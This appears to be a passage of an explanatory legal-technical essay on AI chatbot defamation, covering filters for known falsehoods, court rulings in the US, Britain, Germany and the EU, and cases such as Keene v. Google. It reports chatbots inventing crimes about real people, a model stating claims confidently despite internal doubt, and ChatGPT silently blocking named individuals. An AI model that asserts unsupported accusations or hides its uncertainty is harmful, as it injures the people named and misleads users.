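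Even a perfect lie detector would miss the typical invented accusation. When a chatbot makes up a conviction for Reed, it usually has no stored record that she is innocent, so it is guessing rather than contradicting something it represents as true. A lie detector could also flag a true accusation. If the model had learned from a false report that a jury acquitted Reed, and a user told it to write that the jury convicted her, it would be asserting something it represented as false, even though the conviction really happened.

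Measures of uncertainty come closer to the legal idea of recklessness. Doubt is poor evidence that a statement is false, but under St. Amant the central question is whether the speaker had doubts. If a chatbot counted as the speaker, a high uncertainty score followed by a confident accusation would look a lot like publishing despite serious doubts. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 sometimes fit this pattern, giving confident answers when it was unsure.

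Current law doesn't treat the chatbot as the speaker whose state of mind counts. Under the rule that Adams applied, Starbuck has to prove what responsible people at Google knew. A model's activations are not a person's beliefs, so a probe that reads them matters under this rule only if a person learns something from its output. A legislature could decide to hold companies responsible for what their models represent internally, but that would be a new rule.

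### When the filter's warning becomes evidence

People can learn what a filter flagged through logs, alerts and reports. If a filter flagged the sentence about Reed as likely defamation, the company delivered it anyway, and Reed sued, her lawyer would want the log. The rulings described so far don't involve a filter's warning, so the right-hand column of this table is conjecture.

| What happened to the warning | Closest existing authority | What it might mean for a filter |
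|---|---|---|
| The system stored it and nobody looked | Sullivan: contradictory stories in the newspaper's files didn't prove that the responsible staff knew | An unread log would probably prove little about anyone's knowledge |
| A reviewer read it, saw the evidence and let the answer stand | St. Amant: obvious reasons for doubt can show recklessness | The warning could be strong evidence, at least for later deliveries of the same accusation |
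| Managers turned the warnings off to avoid learning about false accusations | Harte-Hanks: deliberately avoiding the truth can show actual malice | A court might treat the decision in the same way |
| Managers knew only that the chatbot makes mistakes | Walters: general knowledge of errors didn't prove negligence | An average error rate would probably not show knowledge of a particular falsehood |

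A warning's value as evidence also depends on how often such warnings are right. If only 5% of the accusations a detector flags are false, an employee who sees a flag still has good reason to think the accusation is true. The warning is much more serious if the system has searched a nearly complete court index, found no conviction, and been right in 90% of such cases. The Supreme Court has never turned "serious doubts" into a percentage, but it would be hard to call the 5% warning an obvious reason for doubt.

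Companies should therefore be careful how they label a filter's scores. A log entry of "defamation: 0.93" looks like a legal conclusion, which the score can't support. An entry such as "accusation of crime, named person, not checked" would be more accurate and less misleading to a jury.

A fast filter may produce its warning only milliseconds before the user receives the sentence, too late for any employee to read the warning first. The warning can be relevant to a human's state of mind only if the chatbot later repeats the accusation to other users.

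This could tempt companies to keep fewer records, since a recorded warning could help prove what they knew. But deliberately avoiding the truth can also be evidence of actual malice, and a private plaintiff like Reed may need to prove only negligence, in which case a company's failure to do any checking could count against it. In Walters, OpenAI benefited from being able to show how much it had done to reduce errors.

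### The British duty to infer

British law requires some online companies to judge a speaker's state of mind. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, search engines and services where users share material have duties concerning illegal content. To decide whether a post is illegal, a company often has to consider what the person who wrote it knew or intended.

The offence closest to defamation is false communications, in section 179. A person commits it by sending a message containing information they know to be false, if they intend it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to a likely audience and have no reasonable excuse. The offence is narrower than defamation in some ways, because reckless disregard for the truth isn't enough, and neither is harm to reputation alone. A neighbour who posts an invented conviction to get Reed dismissed might defame her without committing the offence.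 The neighbour is much more likely to commit it by sending the same claim to Reed's elderly mother to terrify her.

Under section 192, companies must base the judgement on all the relevant information reasonably available to them. They must treat content as illegal if they have reasonable grounds to infer that every element of the offence is present, including the mental elements, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence might succeed. The regulator Ofcom explains in its *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2024) that this threshold is lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, the standard in criminal courts.

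The Act therefore lowers the certainty companies need, but it gives them no new information about the speaker. If a user posts "Dana Reed was convicted of embezzlement in 2021" and nothing else, a company has no reasonable grounds to infer that the user knows it is false, even if the company has checked and found no conviction. The user may have heard it from a friend. The inference becomes reasonable if the same user admitted in an earlier post to having made it up, or kept repeating the accusation after seeing the court's denial. A filter would need access to the user's history to detect either.

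For content from a bot or another automated tool, section 192 directs the company to consider the mental state of the person who may be assumed to control it, or of the person who actually does, if the company knows who that is. In Britain, as in Delaware, the inquiry therefore concerns a person's state of mind. This works well when somebody sets up a bot to spread a lie about Reed, because the company can try to infer that person's purpose. It works badly when a chatbot invents the accusation, because the developer controls the chatbot in a general sense but doesn't know about the accusation, and the user may have asked an innocent question.

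### An injunction without fault in Munich

Under German law, a court can order a company to stop making a claim without considering the speaker's state of mind. After Google's AI Overviews described the publisher Verlagshaus24 as dishonest, the regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026).

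Under section 1004 of the German Civil Code, a court can order anyone who causes an unlawful interference to stop it, and the judges expressly noted that this doesn't require fault. The publishers didn't ask for damages in these proceedings. Damages under section 823(1) of the same code do require intent or negligence, so the ruling doesn't make Google automatically liable to pay for every false summary.

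Google argued that it only displayed other people's information, so it should be liable only after someone had told it about an obvious violation. German courts have protected ordinary search results in this way, because nobody could run a search engine if they had to check every page. The Munich judges refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews. Google's AI had written new sentences claiming that the publishers were linked to other companies, and none of the cited pages mentioned such a link. Google could at least have compared the summary with its sources.

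The publishers' lawyers had also warned Google, writing on 2 February 2026 and then using its online form, but a search on 10 February still produced a similar summary. The judges considered whether a duty to check arises only after such a notice, but they didn't have to decide because the publishers had given one.

The burden of proof then helped decide whether Google was liable, much as fault does in America. Google had to show that a claim was probably true if it seriously damaged the publishers' reputation, such as the claim that they demanded payment from customers who had already paid. Google pointed to bad customer reviews, but the judges found that anonymous reviews weren't enough. The publishers lost on another claim, that they worked with a certain debt collection company, because the judges didn't think it was damaging enough to shift the burden and the publishers hadn't shown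 it was false.

The absence of a human mind also weakened Google's free-speech defence. The judges classed the remark that the publishers were known for dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects strongly. But they gave it less weight because it came from an algorithm and didn't express any person's conviction, and because it rested on the false link to the other companies.

The ruling is an interim decision and may not last. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains that full proceedings can follow unless Google accepts it as final. Other German courts are divided. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, lists decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that broadly agree with the Munich ruling but rely on different laws. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle part of the question. Grünecker's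 *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes a Berlin decision from four days after the Munich ruling that went the other way. That case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, and the court thought that users understand AI summaries as a digest of other people's websites.

Under the Munich approach, a company that wants to avoid such an injunction has to find accusations that its evidence doesn't support. A filter can often do this by comparing the output with the cited sources, and it doesn't have to judge what anyone knew, which is what it is least able to do. But the approach also gives companies a stronger incentive to suppress true accusations that are hard to prove. As TCI Law points out, the safest course would be for an AI never to make negative statements about people or companies, but such an AI would be useless to someone who wants to know whether an email is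 a scam.

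## Filtering statements already identified as false

Suppose Dana Reed sends the chatbot's developer an official certificate showing that she has no criminal convictions. An employee checks it and adds the claim "Dana Reed, treasurer of the Hillside food bank, was convicted of embezzlement in 2021" to a list of known falsehoods. The filter no longer has to work out whether the accusation is true, only whether a new answer makes it again. For each claim c on the list, it estimates

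m(answer, c) = the probability that the answer asserts c,

and blocks the answer if m reaches a threshold. The list gives the filter outside information about Reed, because it can contain this entry if the conviction is invented and shouldn't if it is real.

The filter's precision depends on the accuracy of both the list and the matching. If 90% of the entries are actually false, and 95% of the answers that the filter matches to an entry assert it, about 86% (0.9 × 0.95) of the blocked answers contain a false accusation. In an earlier example, a filter that blocked every accusation had a precision of 5%.

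But the list covers only statements that somebody has noticed and reported, and Reed may never find out what a chatbot told a stranger about her. If a chatbot makes 300 different false accusations and people report 12 of them, even a perfect matcher will stop repeats of only those 12.

### Three ways to match the Reed claim

The crudest rule blocks every answer that contains the name "Dana Reed". A narrower one blocks the name only when it appears near a word from the accusation, such as "convicted" or "embezzlement". A third uses a language model to check whether the answer means the same as the stored claim, even if the wording differs.

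The table compares the three rules on invented sentences. In these examples, the treasurer has no convictions until 2028, when a court convicts her of embezzlement. Another Dana Reed, a bank clerk in Ohio, has a conviction from 2021.

| Sentence in the answer | Name only | Name plus accusation | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dana Reed of the Hillside food bank was convicted of embezzlement in 2021." | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
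| "The Hillside food bank's treasurer went to prison for embezzlement in 2021." | Misses it | Misses it | Blocks, if it connects the job with Reed |
| "Dana Reed presented the food bank's accounts on Monday." | Wrongly blocks | Passes | Passes |
| "Dana Reed, a bank clerk in Ohio, was convicted of embezzlement in 2021." | Wrongly blocks | Wrongly blocks | Passes, if it separates the two people |
| "Dana Reed was never convicted of embezzlement." | Wrongly blocks | Wrongly blocks | Passes |
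| "A newspaper has withdrawn its report that Dana Reed was convicted of embezzlement." | Wrongly blocks | Wrongly blocks | Passes, if it understands "withdrawn" |
| "A court convicted the treasurer Dana Reed of embezzlement this morning." (written in 2028) | Wrongly blocks | Wrongly blocks | May wrongly block |

The first two rules especially harm Reed because they block the denial and the correction, the sentences she most wants people to read.

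Matching by meaning works only if the filter uses a suitable measure of meaning. A common method turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, but "was convicted" and "was never convicted" can produce very similar lists because they are about the same thing. A developer could use this method to find stored false statements that might match an answer, and then use an entailment model to test whether the answer implies any of them.

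The filter would let "Reed has a criminal record" through because it doesn't imply the stored claim, even though the certificate shows that it is also false. The employee could fix this by storing the broader claim that Reed has a criminal conviction. But the certificate doesn't justify storing "Reed stole from the food bank", because a person can steal without being convicted.

If a person who was falsely reported as convicted is really convicted in 2028, even a good matcher will have trouble distinguishing the true report from the old false one. A small error in a date doesn't normally change whether an accusation is true, so a developer might reasonably tell the filter to ignore such errors, and the filter would then treat the new report as the old false statement. Each entry therefore needs to include the date when somebody last checked it, and the filter should send reports of later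 events for a new check.

Namesakes also cause problems in practice. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that Jeffery Battle, a technologist, sued Microsoft in Maryland because its Bing search engine had confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. Their first names differ only in the order of two letters, so a name filter that tolerates misspellings would treat the two men as one person and block accurate reports about the terrorist along with false ones about the technologist.

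### The names ChatGPT couldn't write

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that the chatbot failed when given the name "David Mayer". According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, it refused to respond and ended the chat if the name appeared anywhere in the prompt. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

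Hood's case is the best-documented link between a blocked name and a defamation complaint. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 over false statements by ChatGPT, and about a month later a Techdirt reader noticed that the chatbot stopped when his name came up. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) wrote that Hood had settled with OpenAI out of court, and that many of the people on the list of blocked names had complained that ChatGPT defamed them.

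OpenAI didn't confirm that complaints were the reason. The Deccan Herald reports that a company spokesperson said ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy, and that OpenAI doesn't comment on individual cases. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. It fixed the problem with that name within days, but the other names still broke the chatbot.

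Complaints don't explain the whole pattern. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT wrote the name of Mark Walters without difficulty in a test, although he had sued OpenAI for defamation the year before. The reporters also considered whether the two law professors, Turley and Zittrain, were on the list because the *New York Times* copyright suit against OpenAI cites their work, but the names of other authors cited in the suit caused no error.

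Willison noted that the problem affected only OpenAI's consumer apps and not its API, the service through which other companies use its models. The block was therefore probably a separate filter in the apps that left the model unchanged. If the model still tended to attribute invented crimes to one of these people, it could have done so in any product built on the API.

Silently blocking a name can also attract attention to the person the block is supposed to protect. Several people are named David Mayer, and Reddit users speculated, without evidence, that the block on that name concerned David Mayer de Rothschild. Someone who got the same error after typing "Dana Reed" might well suspect that Reed had something to hide. A filter would do less harm if it removed only the false sentence and let the chatbot finish its answer.

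### Volokh's notice-and-block proposal

In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), the law professor Eugene Volokh proposed that AI companies block specific false statements after someone reports them. He argued tentatively that a company could meet the actual malice standard if it had notice that its program was producing a particular falsehood and refused to act. To avoid this, companies would need what he calls "notice-and-blocking", which he compares loosely to the system for removing copyright infringements from websites.

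The comparison is loose because a website can delete a file, but a chatbot writes its accusation against Reed afresh each time instead of storing it as a document. The company therefore has to recognise future versions of the accusation, which requires a precise notice. "Your AI keeps lying about me" doesn't identify which statement to block, but a copy of the answer, the question that produced it and the reason it is false would be enough to write a filter entry. In Starbuck's suit against Google, Adams had not seen the letters, so it isn't yet public whether they were that specific.

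Volokh presents his method as a sketch. In a post on his law blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, he acknowledges that language models give slightly different answers to the same question, so searching for a complainant's name near an invented quotation may not be enough. He expects the filter to block some statements it shouldn't and miss some it should block.

Paraphrase is less of an obstacle now than when he wrote, because current language models are much better at recognising reworded claims, but some versions will still get through. Suppose the chatbot accuses Reed in 20% of its answers to a question, and the filter catches 95% of those. One answer in a hundred still contains the accusation, so if 1,000 people ask, about ten will see it. The company can measure this rate by asking the question many times in different words before it tells Reed the problem is fixed.

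### False complaints and who should judge them

A more serious objection is that people can complain about true accusations. In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, Volokh accepts that allowing legal claims over AI output will lead to many more claims, "sound or not". A treasurer who did embezzle money has a strong reason to send a notice, and the company has little reason to resist it.

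To see how little, let p be the chance that a complaint is correct. Suppose that ignoring a correct complaint costs the company $50,000 on average, and that blocking a true statement costs it $50 in lost custom. The company does better by blocking whenever

p × $50,000 > (1 − p) × $50,

which is true if p is above about 0.1%. On these invented figures, it would accept nearly every complaint it received, and a guilty person could remove a real conviction from the chatbot's answers by writing a letter.

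Under American law, a website is generally not liable for a user's defamatory post, even after a complaint, so it doesn't face this pressure. Volokh doesn't think AI companies have similar protection for their programs' output. Much of his article rejects arguments that they do, as a review in Jotwell explains.

Companies could reduce abuse by asking for evidence. Some complaints are easy to check without knowing what the complainant did. If the chatbot quoted a newspaper article about Reed's trial, an employee can look for the article. If the newspaper never published it, the company can block the quotation whether or not Reed is guilty. Legislators could also penalise people who knowingly send false notices, as American copyright law does.

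The company would also be blocking only its own program's words. A newspaper's report of a real conviction, and everyone's posts about it, would stay online. This is a good answer when a user has only asked who runs the food bank, but a weaker one when a tenant or a whistleblower wants help writing down a true accusation.

Evidence won't settle every complaint. If a volunteer says Reed took cash and Reed says she didn't, an employee at an AI company has no good way to choose between them and no power to question either. The company could restrict its list to claims that a court has found false. That would give each entry a neutral judge, but a lawsuit can take years and cost more than a food bank treasurer can afford. Court rulings aren't always reliable either, because the judge may accept the complainant's account without testing it if the defendant never responds.

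A company could separate disputed accusations from disproved ones. The filter would block any new text that asserts a disproved claim. The chatbot could treat a disputed accusation like any other unconfirmed one, and add Reed's denial if a user asks about it. That answer would still do Reed some harm, but she couldn't remove a true accusation just by denying it.

### When a European court orders the match

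European courts can order a company to look for repeats of a statement they have already found unlawful. The leading case began when an Austrian Facebook user shared an article about the Green party's support for a minimum income for refugees and added a comment about the party's chair, Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek. *The CJEU's new filtering case* (Keller, 2019) reports that the user called her a "lousy traitor" and a "corrupt oaf", and described her party as fascist. Austrian courts found the comment defamatory. Austria's supreme court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether it could also order Facebook to block identical and equivalent comments.

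Under the EU's e-commerce directive, governments and courts may not require hosts, which are companies that store what their users post, to monitor everything they store. This rule created a difficulty because Facebook can't find repeats of a comment without comparing it with other people's posts.

The judges allowed such orders in October 2019. As the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-18/18* (2019) summarises the ruling, a court may order a host to remove identical content whoever posted it. It may also order the removal of equivalent content if three conditions are met:

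- the message is essentially unchanged;
- the content includes the elements specified in the order;
- the differences in wording don't require the host to make an independent assessment.

The host can then leave the search to automated tools. Keller quotes the judges on what an order should specify, including the person's name and the circumstances in which the court found the infringement.

An order about Reed could specify her name, her job and the false claim that she was convicted. It would cover "The Hillside treasurer Dana Reed has a conviction for embezzlement" but probably not "Ask Dana Reed what prison food is like", because somebody would have to decide what the second remark implies. The filter also doesn't have to separate fact from opinion. An American court might well treat "corrupt oaf" as a mere insult, but the CJEU took the Austrian finding of illegality as given.

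Keller, a specialist in internet law, argues that the ruling leaves almost no difference between equivalent and identical content, since a court has to describe both precisely enough for a machine to find them. She also objects that a filter blocking "corrupt oaf" regardless of context would remove news reports about the case, political commentary and jokes between friends. An Austrian court had tried to narrow the rule by blocking the phrases only when they appeared next to a picture of Glawischnig-Piesczek, but to comply, Facebook would have needed to run facial recognition on other people's photographs.

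Human reviewers could correct many of these mistakes, but the ruling seems to prevent courts from requiring human review, because a reviewer would be making an independent assessment. Facebook may still use reviewers voluntarily. Keller calculates that if users post half a million comments a minute, an error rate of 0.1% would produce 720,000 wrong decisions a day. A filter that acted only on posts naming one Austrian politician would make far fewer errors, but nearly all of them would affect people discussing that politician.

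The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Facebook and digital rights groups criticised "equivalent content" as too vague, while others welcomed the ruling for giving hosts more responsibility without making them search for all illegal content. Guard models based on language models can now recognise paraphrases that the tools of 2019 would have missed, by using context much as a human reviewer would. The ruling doesn't settle whether that counts as an automated search or as the independent assessment that courts cannot require of hosts.

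Chatbot companies may not be able to rely on these limits, which protect hosts of other people's content. The Munich court that ruled against Google in 2026 treated AI Overviews as Google's own statements. A court that takes this view could order a company to stop repeating a claim and leave the company to work out how.

### Keene v. Google

James Keene sued over false statements that, he says, reappeared after he reported them. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim to Go Forward* (2026) quotes the 14 September 2026 ruling in which Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in northern Illinois refused to dismiss most of the case.

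Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he helped the FBI gather evidence in prison against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, and Keene's conviction was later expunged. His memoir about this became the television series *Black Bird*. He alleges that in May and June 2025 Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence, in one version for murdering three women. The summaries cited a Wikipedia page that, according to the complaint, didn't contain this claim.

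Google argued that a disclaimer accompanies its summaries and that readers could have checked the linked page. Durkin replied that he couldn't resolve at this stage whether a disclaimer appeared, because the parties disagree about it. He also thought that someone who searches for "Jimmy Keene net worth" wants facts and has no reason to doubt a summary that cites a source. He distinguished the Walters case, in which a journalist had deliberately used a chatbot and seen repeated warnings. Keene may proceed over three of the four summaries. The fourth, that he "was convicted of drug trafficking", is much closer to what happened.

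Keene says that he complained to Google three times, on 27 May, 31 May and after 27 June 2025, and that Google apologised and blamed an error by its AI. According to Bot Mutiny, his amended complaint of 14 October 2026 alleges that false statements continued until late September. Google had not yet answered these allegations. The table shows what would have happened if Google had stored the claim "James Keene is serving a life sentence" after the first complaint and matched outputs to it by meaning.

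| Date alleged | Alleged statement | Would the stored claim match? |
|---|---|---|
| By 27 June 2025 | He is serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina | Yes |
| 15 June 2026 | The same claim, in nearly the same words | Yes |
| 8 July 2026 | He was a "successful drug/gun dealer" | No |
| 27 September 2026 | He was a "former drug-dealing kingpin" | No |
| 28 September 2026 | He received ten years in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy, without the possibility of parole | No |

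If the allegations are accurate, even a simple matcher should have caught the June 2026 statement, which came almost a year after Keene's last report to Google. The complaint doesn't show what Google did in the meantime. It may have done nothing, or it may have corrected the answers to the searches Keene reported and missed others.

The later statements are harder to match because they mix truth with alleged falsehood. Keene received a ten-year sentence for a drug offence, but he says he never sold guns, never faced a weapons charge and was never a "kingpin". A filter that blocked his name near "prison" or "drugs" would block an accurate summary of his memoir, and one that blocked his name near "life sentence" would block text that mentioned him and correctly said that Hall received a life sentence.

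A complaint about one false statement can also warn that the AI may make others about the same person. After the first apology, Google could have flagged Keene's name and sent every new accusation about him to a slower check against the cited sources. That check might have caught the weapons claims, which no stored entry covered, while still allowing statements about the drug conviction that Keene admits.
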